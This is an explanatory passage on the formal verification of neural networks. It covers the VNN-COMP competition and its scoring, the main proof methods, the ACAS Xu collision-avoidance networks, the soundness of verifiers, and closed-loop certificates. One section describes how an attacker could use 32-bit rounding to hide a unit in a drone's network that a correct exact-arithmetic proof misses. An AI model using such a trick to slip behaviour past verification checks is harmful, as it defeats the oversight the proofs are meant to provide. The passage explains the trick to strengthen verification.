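A workshop on Formal Methods for ML-Enabled Autonomous Systems (FoMLAS) began in 2018. In 2024 the Symposium on AI Verification (SAIV), which meets alongside CAV, replaced it and another workshop, WOLVERINE. Pulina and Tacchella both served on SAIV's programme committee that year. The symposium is still small, and Giacobbe and Lukina (2026) report in *Preface* that it accepted 13 of 28 submissions in 2025. The 2026 proceedings, *AI Verification*, contain 17 full papers and four competition contributions, from 34 submissions.

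Researchers set up the competition, VNN-COMP, because they were publishing dozens of verification papers a year, often with their own new benchmarks, and users could not tell which tool to choose. *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (Brix, Müller and colleagues, 2023) describes how it developed. In 2020 eight teams ran their tools on their own computers, which had from 4 to 40 processors, so nobody could compare the times fairly. From 2021 the organisers ran all the tools on rented machines of similar cost. A correct answer usually earned a team 10 points and a wrong one lost it 100, which put soundness well ahead of speed.

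In 2021, when tools contradicted each other, the organisers decided the result by majority vote. Since 2022, a tool that reports a violation has had to supply the input that causes it, so anyone can check the report by running that input through the network. A false proof is harder to catch, because another tool has to find a violation that the first one missed. The competition has continued every year, and its seventh edition took place in Lisbon in July 2026.

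The VNN-COMP competition needed common formats, so since 2021 it has used ONNX, an existing file format for networks, and VNN-LIB, a format for the properties to be checked. In VNN-LIB, the user writes limits on the inputs and the negation of the desired property, such as "the score for *left* is at least the score for *right*". The tool then looks for an input that satisfies all these conditions. If none exists, the property holds.

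*VNN-LIB 2.0* (Roy, Antony and colleagues, 2026) identifies serious faults in the first version of the VNN-LIB standard. That version had no precise grammar, so tools adopted incompatible variants. A query could mention only one network and could not specify what kind of numbers the tool should assume. Many verifiers treat a network's numbers as exact, but the network runs in floating-point arithmetic. In the common 32-bit form, 16,777,216 + 1 equals 16,777,216, so a proof about exact numbers may not hold for the program that runs. Version 2.0, released in December 2025, lets users state the number type and refer to several networks. Its designers also defined the meaning of every query mathematically and checked the standard's consistency in a proof assistant.

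### Learning in the service of proof

Formal methods researchers also adopted tools from machine learning. Every team in the first VNN-COMP used ordinary processors, but by 2022 the top three teams all used graphics processors, the hardware used to train neural networks. In 2021 the organisers used a simple adversarial attack to identify the easy violations and awarded fewer points for them.

Learning can also help construct a proof or a correct program. Seshia and colleagues describe counterexample-guided inductive synthesis, in which a learner proposes solutions and a verifier checks them. Suppose a drone needs a rule for when to turn back. The learner proposes turning back at 20 percent battery. The verifier searches a model of the permitted winds and finds a flight home that uses 26 percent. The learner adds this case to its examples and proposes 26 percent, but the verifier finds a flight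 that uses 31 percent. When the learner proposes 31 percent, the verifier proves that no flight home in those winds uses more, and the process stops.

Formal methods researchers can use learning here without trusting it, because the guarantee comes entirely from the verifier. A poor learner wastes time but cannot make a false statement pass the check. A learned controller is much harder to use safely, because its mistakes reach the machine it controls unless something else stops them.

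The same division of labour works in theorem proving. At each step, a prover may have thousands of known facts to choose from. A learned model can suggest which to try, while a small, conventional program checks that each step is valid. The Dagstuhl organisers gave this subject a session, and SAIV invites work on both AI for formal methods and formal methods for AI. Participants at a later NII Shonan Meeting in Japan discussed AI-assisted verification and the verification of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind many current AI systems.

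## How does a neural network verifier prove a property?

A verifier that checks a network in open loop starts from the network, a set of permitted inputs and a set of forbidden outputs. The property holds if no permitted input produces a forbidden output. A network with one input and two hidden ReLU units is enough to show how the main methods work:

y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), for x between −1 and 1.

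The property is that y never exceeds 1, so any output above 1 is forbidden. A person can see that this network computes the absolute value of x, which makes the property obvious, but a verifier needs a procedure that also works for networks no person can read.

### Why the question is hard

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) showed that deciding whether a ReLU network can produce a forbidden output is NP-complete. Checking a proposed counterexample is easy, because it only requires running the network once. But finding one, or showing that none exists, is at least as hard as any other problem whose solutions are easy to check.

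A set of test problems called SAT ReLU makes the difficulty concrete. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues describe it in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (2025). Each problem starts from a logical formula made of clauses such as "a or b or not c", and the question is whether some choice of true and false values satisfies every clause. No known algorithm answers this quickly for all large formulas. To turn the formula into a network, each variable becomes an input between 0 and 1, and each clause becomes a ReLU unit. One way to write the unit for the clause above is

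ReLU(1 − a − b − (1 − c)).

If the inputs are all 0 or 1, this expression is 0 when the clause holds and 1 when it fails. Two more units per variable rule out the values in between. For example, ReLU(a) − ReLU(2a − 1) is 0 at a = 0 and a = 1 and positive between them. The formula has a solution exactly when some input makes all these expressions zero at once. So a verifier that was fast on every network could also solve every formula quickly.

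In the worst case, a verifier may have to check the on-off patterns of the units one by one, and 300 units have about 10⁹⁰ patterns. Verifiers are still useful because on many practical queries they can rule out huge numbers of patterns at once.

### Bounds, and what to do when they are too loose

Interval arithmetic, the method that needs the least computation, computes the range of each unit separately. For x between −1 and 1, ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) each lie between 0 and 1, so their sum lies between 0 and 2. This bound is sound but too loose to prove the property. The sum could reach 2 only if x were 1 and −1 at the same time, but interval arithmetic doesn't account for both units depending on the same x.

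A linear relaxation keeps that record. If the input z of a ReLU unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u, the output never rises above the straight line through the two ends of its graph:

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

Here l = −1 and u = 1, so ReLU(x) ≤ (x + 1)/2 and ReLU(−x) ≤ (1 − x)/2. When the verifier adds these two upper bounds, x cancels and the total is 1, which proves the property.

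Splitting into cases also proves the property. If x is at least 0, the first unit is on and the other is off, so y = x, which is at most 1. If x is at most 0, then y = −x, which is also at most 1. The network is linear within each case, so the answer is exact. But each undecided unit can double the number of cases.

Often neither linear bounds nor a few splits would be enough alone to prove a property. Suppose the network becomes y = ReLU(x) − 2·ReLU(x − ½) and y must stay below 0.6. Its true maximum is 0.5, at x = ½. Because of the minus sign, an upper bound on y needs a *lower* line for ReLU(x − ½). Any line a(x − ½) with a slope a between 0 and 1 is valid. The bound on y is 1 with a = 0, 3 with a = 1, and 0.75 with a = ¼, which is the lowest bound any slope gives. The relaxation therefore cannot prove the property without a split, but it can after a split on the sign of x. For negative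 x, both units output 0, so y is 0. For positive x, the first unit is exactly x, and the slope a = ½ gives a bound of 0.5.

### Reluplex and the logic solvers

Researchers in automated reasoning approached the problem with satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers, which decide whether a formula that mixes logic and arithmetic has a solution. Pulina and Tacchella's robot arm proof had relied on a related solver. An ordinary SMT solver can express a ReLU unit only as "either on or off", and it then tends to work through the combinations of on and off units.

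Reluplex, which Katz and colleagues presented at CAV in 2017, postpones those choices. It extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for systems of linear equations and inequalities. Simplex keeps a trial value for every variable, looks for one that is outside its limits, and moves it back while adjusting others so that the equations still hold. Reluplex treats the input and the output of each ReLU unit as separate variables and lets them disagree for a while. Katz and colleagues work through the same equations as in the example above, and ask whether some x between 0 and 1 makes y at least 0.5:

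1. Every variable starts at 0. That is too low for y, so Reluplex sets y to 0.5.
2. Since y is the sum of the two units' outputs, Reluplex raises the output of the first unit to 0.5.
3. The input of that unit is still 0, and ReLU(0) is not 0.5, so Reluplex raises the input to 0.5 as well.
4. That input is x, so x becomes 0.5. The input of the other unit becomes −0.5, which agrees with its output of 0. Everything is now consistent, and x = 0.5 is a solution.

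Reluplex found this solution without splitting. To prove that y never exceeds 1, it would search for an x between −1 and 1 with y above 1. No such x exists, so no repair can succeed. After repairing the same unit five times, Reluplex splits the problem into two cases, one with the unit on and one with it off. Both cases lead to a contradiction, which proves the property.

Splits also tighten the limits on other variables, which can settle further units. Katz and colleagues found that splitting about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle all the others. They compared Reluplex with four SMT solvers and the commercial optimiser Gurobi on eight simple queries about two aircraft networks. Every query had a solution, and the time limit was four hours. Two of the SMT solvers found no solutions, the other two found two each, and Gurobi found three. Reluplex found all eight, taking between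 2 and 93 seconds for each. These networks have 300 hidden units, while earlier dedicated tools had handled networks with 10 to 20. Researchers still build on the method, for instance in *Conv-Reluplex* (2026), a framework for the convolutional networks common in image processing.

### Integer variables and shapes

Gurobi comes from operations research, where people plan timetables and deliveries by combining linear inequalities with yes-or-no decisions. Such a problem is called a mixed-integer program. A ReLU unit fits this form if a variable δ, which must be 0 or 1, records whether the unit is on. For the first unit of the example, with output P, the constraints are

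P ≥ 0, P ≥ x, P ≤ δ and P ≤ x + 1 − δ.

The constraints force P = x when δ = 1 and P = 0 when δ = 0. The solver first lets δ take fractional values, which makes the problem easy. The highest possible P is then (x + 1)/2, the same line as in the linear relaxation. If that is not precise enough, the solver fixes some of the δ variables and tries again. In the comparison by Katz and colleagues, Gurobi was quick whenever it didn't have to split cases this way and ran out of time whenever it did. Mixed-integer solvers do much better with tight limits on each unit's input, and some current verifiers compute those limits first and then give small networks to Gurobi.

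Abstract interpretation comes from the analysis of ordinary programs. The idea is to run a program on a whole set of values at once, with a simple shape that is guaranteed to contain the true set. Intervals correspond to boxes, the simplest shape. Many network verifiers use zonotopes, which describe every quantity as a sum of shared terms. In the example, a zonotope analysis can write the two outputs as

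ReLU(x) = ¼ + ½x + ¼e₁ and ReLU(−x) = ¼ − ½x + ¼e₂,

where e₁ and e₂ stand for unknown errors between −1 and 1. The sum is ½ + ¼e₁ + ¼e₂, which lies between 0 and 1, so the zonotope proves the property too. PyRAT, from the French research institute CEA-List, works this way. So does CORA, from the Technical University of Munich, which also analyses closed loops. NNV, from Vanderbilt University, uses another shape called a star set, which can represent the output of a ReLU network exactly if the tool is allowed to split.

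### Branch and bound on graphics processors

The most successful verifiers combine linear bounds that are quick to compute with splitting, in an old optimisation technique called branch and bound. The verifier computes a bound, stops if it proves the property, and otherwise splits the problem and repeats the process on each part. Machine learning researchers developed much of the version for neural networks and published it largely at their own conferences, such as NeurIPS and ICLR.

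The leading example is α,β-CROWN, whose team is based mainly at the University of Illinois. It starts with a linear expression for the output and works backwards through the layers. At each layer it replaces every ReLU unit with an upper or lower line, depending on the sign of the unit's coefficient, until only the network's inputs remain. The largest value of the resulting linear expression over a box of inputs is easy to compute. The α in the name refers to the adjustable slopes, like the a = ¼ above, which the program tunes by gradient ascent, a method closely related to the one used to train networks. The β refers to multipliers for the splits. On a branch where a unit's input z is at least 0, adding βz to an upper bound keeps it valid for any β ≥ 0, so the program tunes β to make the bound as tight as possible.

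Almost all of this is matrix multiplication, the operation that graphics processors perform for ordinary neural networks. A verifier can therefore work on a large batch of branches at once. The simplex method is harder to run this way because each step depends on the one before.

Some problems need branching much more than others. SuperSimple, an entry in the 2026 competition, uses the same bound computations as α,β-CROWN, including the tuned slopes, but never splits. On the aircraft networks, it proved 54 of the 139 properties that hold, while α,β-CROWN proved all 139. On a set of malware classifiers, however, SuperSimple settled 149 of 150 queries.

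### The aircraft networks

The 300-unit networks in these comparisons come from a prototype of ACAS Xu, the collision avoidance system for which engineers compressed a large table of scores into neural networks. The 45 networks together take up less than three megabytes. Each network covers one combination of the previous advisory and the time until the two aircraft reach the same altitude. The five inputs are the distance and direction of the other aircraft, its heading, and the speeds of both aircraft. The five outputs are scores for "clear of conflict", a weak or strong left turn, and a weak or strong right turn, and the system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

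Engineers had tested earlier versions of the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters. Katz and colleagues considered that insufficient for networks with continuous inputs, and checked ten properties with Reluplex.

| Property | Networks checked | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: if the intruder is distant and much slower, the "clear of conflict" score stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 proved, 4 unfinished | 110 hours |
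| 2: in similar situations, "clear of conflict" is never the worst option | 36 | 1 proved, 35 violated | 23 hours |
| 3 and 4: if the intruder is directly ahead, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | All proved | 11 hours |
| 5, 6, 9 and 10: the advice is consistent in a given region | 1 each | All proved | 89 hours |
| 7: with a large vertical separation, the advice is never a strong turn | 1 | Unfinished | – |
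| 8: with a large vertical separation and a previous "weak left", the advice is "clear of conflict" or "weak left" | 1 | Violated | 11 hours |

The 35 violations of property 2 turned out to be acceptable. The networks strongly tend to repeat their previous advice, so after a turn they may rate "clear of conflict" as the worst option even when the intruder is far away. The verifier had exposed a mistake in the specification, so the number of violated properties does not measure how dangerous a network is.

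The competition later adopted the ten properties as a standard test. Properties 1 to 4 apply to all 45 networks and the other six to one network each, which makes 186 queries. In 2025 each query had a limit of 116 seconds, to fit the whole set into six hours. The original runs had taken anywhere from seconds to days. In July 2026 three tools settled all 186 queries. The property holds in 139 of them and fails in 47. PyRAT needed less than three seconds for each of the first 45 queries on the list. Better hardware accounts for some of the improvement, but some of the 2017 queries did not finish. The benchmark is now routine enough that MathWorks includes it in its commercial software as a worked example, *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks*. None of these proofs shows that two aircraft will stay apart if they follow the networks' advice, because showing that requires a closed-loop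 check.

### The competitions of 2025 and 2026

The aircraft networks are small by the standards of VNN-COMP. In 2025 its benchmarks ranged from SAT ReLU networks with as few as 100 parameters to VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million. Seven tools completed the competition. They still earned 10 points for a correct answer, but lost 150 for an incorrect one, up from 100. A timeout or "unknown" scored zero, and tools no longer earned a bonus for speed. The best tool on each benchmark received 100 points and the others a proportional share, so a benchmark with a thousand queries did not count more than one with twelve.

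α,β-CROWN won the 16-benchmark regular track with 1,566.9 of a possible 1,600 points, solving 2,575 queries. Kaulen and colleagues observed that the best tools "seem to converge" on linear bound propagation with branch and bound, run on graphics processors.

The same approach led again in July 2026, when the regular track had 24 benchmarks and a highest possible score of 2,400. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that α,β-CROWN solved 3,164 of the 3,373 queries, or 94 percent. The two years' totals are not directly comparable because the queries changed.

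| Tool | Solved in 2025 | Score in 2025 (of 1,600) | Solved in 2026 | Score in 2026 (of 2,400) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2,575 | 1,566.9 | 3,164 | 2,344.0 |
| Vibecheck | – | – | 3,108 | 2,278.6 |
| PyRAT | 2,092 | 1,228.4 | 2,679 | 1,813.6 |
| NeuralSAT | 2,437 | 1,430.2 | 2,637 | 1,725.5 |
| NNV | 1,101 | 796.4 | 1,991 | 1,149.5 |
| CORA | 1,872 | 987.2 | 1,776 | 1,055.5 |

An AI wrote Vibecheck, the runner-up in 2026. Doug Wehbe and Stanley Bak of Stony Brook University created it in two months with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, and it finished ahead of verifiers that research groups had spent years building. It combines most of the methods described above. The competition's organisers, who include Bak, recorded no incorrect answers from it.

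Parameter counts are a poor guide to difficulty. In 2026 α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties of VGGNet16, though some allowed a change to only one pixel. It proved only 123 of 200 properties for two much smaller vision transformers, which had about 70,000 parameters each and had been kept shallow and narrow to help the verifiers. On binarised traffic sign classifiers, whose weights are mostly restricted to +1 and −1, no tool proved any of the 45 properties, and the only successes were counterexamples. Difficulty depends more on how many units remain undecided after the first bounds and how large a set of inputs the property covers. Some benchmark designers also remove easy queries in advance, so a success rate applies only to the chosen test set.

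### Can the verdicts be trusted?

Verifiers are complicated programs, and some of their answers are wrong. In 2026 the competition organisers counted 955 incorrect or unsupported answers from a new tool called Agate. Its developer traced the poor result partly to a last-minute bug that corrupted its counterexamples. NeuralSAT, an established tool, had 94 such answers, 86 of them on one benchmark of sentence classifiers. Each carried a penalty of 150 points, so NeuralSAT's total for that benchmark was negative even though it solved 89 percent of the queries. The penalty has a limited effect on the final ranking because a negative total counts as zero. Those 86 answers could lower NeuralSAT's score by no more than the 100 points available for that benchmark.

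The organisers can only penalise errors that they detect, and on hard queries perhaps no tool can expose another's false proof. On the vision transformer benchmark, a tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200 properties, 77 more than α,β-CROWN, and received full marks because nobody produced a counterexample. The benchmark's designers had removed most queries with known violations, and they warn that it may not reveal unsound verifiers. ACT may have a better method for these networks, but it proved only 35 properties on a set of ordinary image classifiers where α,β-CROWN proved 127, and it gave ten incorrect or unsupported answers elsewhere.

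Two other benchmarks can expose a verifier's wrong answers. SAT ReLU has known answers because its designer starts from 50 formulas with a solution and 50 without. SoundnessBench contains queries with deliberately hidden violations that standard attacks tend to miss, so a tool that reports a proof for one of these is wrong. Of the 60 SoundnessBench queries in 2026, α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 45 and Vibecheck to 39. CORA found none, but it proved 14 properties without an error and left the rest open, as a sound verifier should when it can find neither a proof nor a violation. NeuralSAT gave eight incorrect answers, and α,β-CROWN gave one even though its own team had designed the benchmark. These results are fairly reassuring about the leading tools, but the test networks are simple and synthetic, so they would not reveal a bug in a tool's code for transformers.

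### Rounding errors

Even a bug-free verifier can give a wrong answer about the network that actually runs, because computers round numbers. SMT solvers typically avoid the problem by calculating with exact fractions. Katz and colleagues used ordinary rounded arithmetic in Reluplex because exact arithmetic is usually at least ten times slower. Reluplex estimated its accumulated error every 5,000 steps and recalculated its equations if the error exceeded one millionth. Katz and colleagues acknowledged that this did not guarantee soundness.

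An attacker can exploit rounding to fool a verifier. The attacker could add a unit to the delivery drone's network that computes ReLU(x + 16,777,216) for a reading x between 0 and 1, and have the next layer subtract 16,777,216 to give a result r. In exact arithmetic, r equals x. In 32-bit arithmetic, r is 0, because the representable numbers just above 16,777,216 are two apart and the sum rounds down. A further unit that computes ReLU(x − r) always outputs 0 in exact arithmetic but outputs x on the drone's computer. If the attacker connects that unit to the score for "east" with a large weight, the drone can fly into the building even though a verifier has correctly proved that the exact network never would.

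Two processors can also get different outputs from the same network by accident, if they add up the same terms in a different order. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, for example, adding 1 to 16,777,216 twice leaves it unchanged, while adding 2 once gives 16,777,218. In 2025 Kaulen and colleagues found counterexamples that violated a property on the machine where the tool had run, but not on the machine used for evaluation. They had not seen this in earlier competitions, and they responded by scoring the results twice.

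The strict scoring accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property with no numerical tolerance when the organisers ran it. The tolerant scoring allowed a discrepancy of one millionth. α,β-CROWN won either way and rose to the maximum of 1,600 points under tolerant scoring, while NNV and nnenum, a tool from Stony Brook, swapped fifth and sixth place. The number of incorrect answers changed much more, because accepting more counterexamples means that more of the competing proofs count as wrong. CORA's rose from 2 to 20, NeuralSAT's from 5 to 17, and NNV's from none to 19. For SobolBox, which relies on sampling and does not promise soundness, the number rose from 55 to 437.

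But a tolerance can also make a correct proof look wrong. The small network at the start of this section never outputs more than 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that y stays below 1.0000005. With a tolerance of one millionth, x = 1 would still count as a counterexample, because its output of 1 is close enough to the forbidden range. The tolerant scoring in effect held the tools to a stricter property than the one they had been given.

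Ladner and colleagues describe the compromise that followed in 2026. A counterexample's input must satisfy the specification exactly, and the organisers compute its output with a fixed version of standard software on an ordinary processor. The counterexample earns full points if that output violates the property exactly or comes within 0.0001 of doing so, but only an exact violation can refute another tool's proof. The rule is sensible for a competition because a near miss no longer discredits a correct proof. However, it does not settle which of two machines is right, and the organisers acknowledge that their reference calculation is itself rounded.

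A verifier can also allow for rounding in its own calculations by always rounding its bounds outwards. PyRAT's developers report that their tool is sound in this sense on ordinary processors. They don't claim this for graphics processors, which the fastest verifiers depend on.

### Proofs that another program can check

A more thorough remedy for verifier bugs is to require evidence for proofs, as the competition already does for violations. For y = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), the evidence could be the split on the sign of x and a short calculation for each case. If x ≥ 0, then y = x ≤ 1, which contradicts y > 1. If x ≤ 0, then y = −x ≤ 1, which also contradicts y > 1. For larger networks, each case comes with a list of multipliers. A checker multiplies the inequalities by these numbers, adds them up, and confirms that the result is impossible, such as 0 ≥ 1. It must also confirm that the cases cover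 every permitted input. The checker does not need to search, so it can be a short program that uses exact fractions.

The difficulty is the size of the proof, because every case at the end of a chain of splits needs its own calculation. The 41 proofs of property 1 for the aircraft networks took about 1.5 million splits, or 37,000 per network. A verifier that runs on a graphics processor would also have to save information it normally discards, and its rounded multipliers might not add up exactly. Ladner and colleagues cite three papers on producing such proofs. The earliest, from 2022, was co-written by Guy Katz and Clark Barrett, two of Reluplex's creators. The competition's organisers describe mandatory proofs as a long-term goal, and in 2026 a tool could still earn full points for reporting, without supporting evidence, that a property holds.

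Checking proofs has become more important now that an AI can write a leading verifier, because a short checker is much easier for people to inspect than Vibecheck's code. Users with a checked proof no longer have to trust the verifier, but they still have to trust the proof's description of the network. If that description uses exact numbers and so ignores rounding, the drone with the hidden rounding trap would still pass.

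## How is a network verified together with the machine it steers?

In 2017 Katz and colleagues proved that the ACAS Xu networks never advise "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. Bak and Tran (2022) showed in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* that an aircraft following the same networks' advice can still collide with another. The two results are compatible because the 2017 proof covers one advisory at a time, and the next advisory, a second later, may reverse the turn.

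### Searching backwards from a collision

Bak and Tran made assumptions that favour the system. The sensors are perfect, and the aircraft that carries the system (the ownship) follows every advisory exactly and immediately. Both aircraft keep a constant speed, and the other one (the intruder) flies in a straight line. The two collide if they are at the same altitude and less than 500 feet (152 metres) apart horizontally, and the analysis checks for this only once a second. A real system would also face sensor noise, slow pilots and turning intruders, so a failure under these assumptions is serious.

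The search runs backwards in time and uses rounded positions, speeds and headings, so that it only has to run the networks on a finite list of inputs:

1. Divide all possible collisions into small cells. Bak and Tran began with 1,267,200.
2. For each cell and each possible last advisory, calculate exactly where the aircraft must have been one second earlier.
3. Run the networks on the rounded states in that earlier set, and keep the states in which they really would have given that advisory.
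4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, the cell is unreachable. If the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet (18.5 kilometres) apart, where the system is not yet active, the search has found a complete path from a normal start to a collision.

The search usually found such a path in less than a minute. Bak and Tran then replayed the encounters without rounding, and the aircraft still collided. In one encounter, the ownship is already moving out of the path of a faster aircraft behind it when the networks turn it back into that path. In another, the advice flips from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the collision, just as the intruder's bearing passes from −180 to +180 degrees. Both numbers mean the same direction, but they are very different inputs to the network.

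Many of the collisions involved a slow ownship and a fast intruder. When Bak and Tran restricted the ownship's speed to between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, the search covered 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no collisions. This proves that no collisions occur under that restriction, but only for the system with rounded inputs. They found another collision in the original system at 964 feet per second.

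Random testing would have missed much of this. Bak and Tran simulated 150 million encounters at equal altitude and another 150 million with converging altitudes, and found an average of 17 collisions per 1.5 million simulations in the first group and 0.07 in the second. The fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second. These results concern an early prototype and don't show that the system does more harm than good. Its designers judged it by how much it reduces near collisions overall, and a system can do well on that measure while still causing collisions that would not otherwise have happened.

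### Following every trajectory at once

Most closed-loop tools use reachability analysis, which works forwards from the set of all permitted starting states. They calculate a set that is certain to contain every state the machine could be in a moment later. In the cruise control problem from the ARCH competition, for example, the network's car starts 79 to 100 metres behind the lead car. Its starting speed is 30 to 30.2 metres a second, so the required gap is about 52 metres at first.

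The state consists of six numbers: the position *x*, speed *v* and acceleration *a* of each car. For both cars the model is

ẋ = v, v̇ = a, ȧ = −2a + 2c − 0.0001v²,

where *c* is the commanded acceleration and the last term represents air resistance. The lead car's command is −2. The network, which has five layers of 20 units, sets the other car's command every 0.1 seconds.

1. The tool works out the range of each network input. The gap is 79 to 100 metres and grows at 1.8 to 2.2 metres a second.
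2. It bounds the network's output over those ranges by bound propagation. Suppose it finds that *c* is between −1 and 0.5.
3. It pushes the whole set through the equations for 0.1 seconds, rounding outwards. The gap is now between 79.17 and 100.22 metres, and the network's car travels at between 29.99 and 30.21 metres a second, so the required gap is at most 52.3 metres. The requirement has held so far.
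4. It repeats the process from the new set, 49 more times, to cover five seconds.

This is difficult because each step starts from an overestimate and adds to it. Suppose a hovering drone is at most 1 metre from its target position, and its controller moves it back by half its distance from the target every second. After ten seconds it is within a millimetre. A tool that uses plain intervals calculates that the position *x* is between −1 and 1 and the correction is between −0.5 and 0.5. It then adds the two ranges and gets −1.5 to 1.5, because it doesn't track how the correction depends on *x*. The calculated range grows by half at every step, and after ten seconds it extends about 58 metres on each side of the target. If the tool instead stores the correction as −*x*/2, the sum is *x*/2 and the range shrinks as it should.

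Tools therefore try to preserve such dependencies. CROWN-Reach, an extension of the network verifier α,β-CROWN, combines linear bounds on the network with Taylor models for the machine. A Taylor model is a polynomial with an error margin. A tool can also split the starting set, much as network verifiers split their inputs.

### The 2026 competition

Sasaki and colleagues report that four tools attempted 12 problems in 2026. Manzanas Lopez, Althoff and colleagues counted five tools on the same problems in the *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report* (2025). The table gives some of the 2026 results. Where it shows only a time, the tool proved the property.

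| Problem | State variables | CORA | CROWN-Reach | immrax | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise control | 6 | 3.2 s | 2.9 s | 0.1 s | 0.5 s |
| Single pendulum | 2 | 4.1 s | 0.6 s | Violated | 4.1 s |
| Double pendulum, less robust controller | 4 | Unknown | 67 s | – | 825 s |
| Airplane | 12 | Violated | Violated | – | Violated |
| Quadrotor | 12 | 33 s | 3,466 s | – | Unknown |
| Robot navigation, standard training | 4 | 412 s | 135 s | – | Not proved |
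| Robot navigation, set-based training | 4 | 2.3 s | 22 s | 33 s | 7.6 s |
| Pole on a cart | 4 | Only for a smaller starting set | Unknown | – | – |
| Spacecraft docking | 4 | Unknown | – | – | Unknown |

The cruise control result is less impressive than it may seem. In five seconds the braking lead car travels about 139 metres. A following car that held 30.2 metres a second would travel 151 metres, so the gap would still be at least 67 metres. To break the rule, the network would have to make the car accelerate at roughly 1 metre per second squared for the whole five seconds, and even fairly loose bounds can rule that out.

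The number of state variables does not predict difficulty well. The pole on a cart has only four, but its network issues a command every 0.02 seconds for ten seconds, so error accumulates over 500 steps instead of 50. CORA succeeded only after shrinking each variable's starting range to 40 percent of its width, which leaves less than 3 percent of the original volume. For the quadrotor, CROWN-Reach split the starting set into 1,024 parts, and JuliaReach proved the property only with each of the six starting ranges cut to a hundredth of its width. In spacecraft docking, the speed limit depends on the distance to the other craft. No tool proved the property for the full starting set, though simulations suggest the controller is safe.

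Training made a large difference to verification time. The two navigation networks are the same size, but one team trained the second on whole sets of states instead of single points, and CORA verified it about 180 times faster than the first.

Progress since 2025 was mostly in speed. The four returning tools settled essentially the same problems as before, but JuliaReach, for example, cut its time on the double pendulum from 40 minutes to 14. None of the networks has more than a thousand neurons or five hidden layers, so they are much smaller than the largest networks that tools can check in open loop.

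### Certificates

A five-second proof is of limited use for a car that drives for hours. A certificate can cover unlimited time, because its conditions concern only what happens next from each state. Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, set out the main kinds. Let π be the controller and g(x) = f(x, π(x)) the state that follows x. A Lyapunov function V shows that the machine settles at a target state x*. It must satisfy

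V(x*) = 0, V(x) > 0 for every other x, and V(g(x)) ≤ (1 − κ)V(x),

for some fixed κ between 0 and 1. V resembles the height of a ball in a bowl. It falls by at least a fixed fraction at each step, so the ball ends up at the bottom. For the hovering drone, V(x) = x² works. The distance halves each second, so V falls to a quarter of its value, and κ can be 0.75.

A real controller usually works only in part of the state space, so the verifier checks only the states in a chosen box where V is below some level ρ. From each of these states, V must fall and the next state must still be in the box. The next state then also has V below ρ, so the same argument applies at every later step. For a machine that moves continuously, the requirement that V fall becomes ∇V(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≤ −κV(x), where the left side is the rate at which V changes along the machine's path. In this case Li and colleagues leave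 a small region around the target out of the check. Their proof therefore shows that the machine enters this region and stays there, but not that it settles exactly on the target.

A barrier function h shows that the machine stays out of danger, whether or not it settles. It is negative in every unsafe state, and wherever h(x) ≥ 0 it must satisfy

∇h(x)·f(x, π(x)) ≥ −αh(x)

for some positive α. Suppose a drone must stay at least 2 metres from a wall, and let h be its distance from the wall minus 2. With α = 1, it may approach at 10 metres a second when it is 12 metres away and at 1 metre a second when it is 3 metres away. At 2 metres it may not approach at all.

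### Learning the certificate too

Finding V or h by hand is hard for complicated machines, so researchers often train a second network as the certificate. They commonly use the loop of proposals and counterexamples that Seshia and colleagues described. Here the learner proposes a controller and a certificate together. A counterexample is a state that violates one of the conditions, and that state is added to the training data.

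Li and colleagues note that the counterexample loop typically needs a carefully designed starting point and may end with networks that are slow to verify. An alternative is to use the verifier, α,β-CROWN, during training. Its bounds vary smoothly enough with the network's weights for a training program to improve the bounds directly. The program divides the state space into boxes, computes a guaranteed lower limit on the safety margin in each box, and adjusts the weights wherever that limit is negative. For a quadrotor moving in two dimensions, this produced a model five times faster to verify than one from the counterexample loop.

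*Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems* (2026) removes the separate check. Its training objective covers whole sets of states, so a certificate is valid once training converges. On most of the test problems, training converged within a few passes through the data. FOSSIL, an established tool that uses the counterexample loop, often needed many rounds of up to 1,000 passes each. Set-based training does not always converge, and machines with more complicated dynamics required deeper networks.

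Verification has also become faster. *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation* (Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues, 2025) compares its method with dReal, a logic solver that earlier tools relied on. On two certificates with 128 hidden units each, the new method took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, while dReal took 635 and 1,820 seconds. The largest certificate, with 512 hidden units, took the new method 145 seconds, and dReal timed out. The slowest case had only 128 units but took 36 minutes and required about three million regions. Kaulen and colleagues describe a new way for α,β-CROWN to discard parts of the state space early, which can cut the time for checking neural Lyapunov functions by more than half.

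These sizes are for the certificate, not a learned controller. Vertovec and colleagues verify control barrier functions, which guarantee that in every state with h(x) ≥ 0 some permitted command satisfies the barrier condition, but another component still has to choose that command. The size of the certificate and the number of state variables remain the main obstacles to verification.

### When the wind is random

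If gusts of wind can push a drone anywhere, no function will fall at every step, but one may still fall on average. A supermartingale is a quantity whose expected next value is never higher than its current value. Suppose V is a function of the drone's state that is a supermartingale until the drone arrives. Suppose also that V is never negative, is at most 1 wherever the drone may start, and is at least 100 in every crash state. Then the probability of a crash is at most 1 in 100, since a higher probability would make the expected value of V exceed 1.

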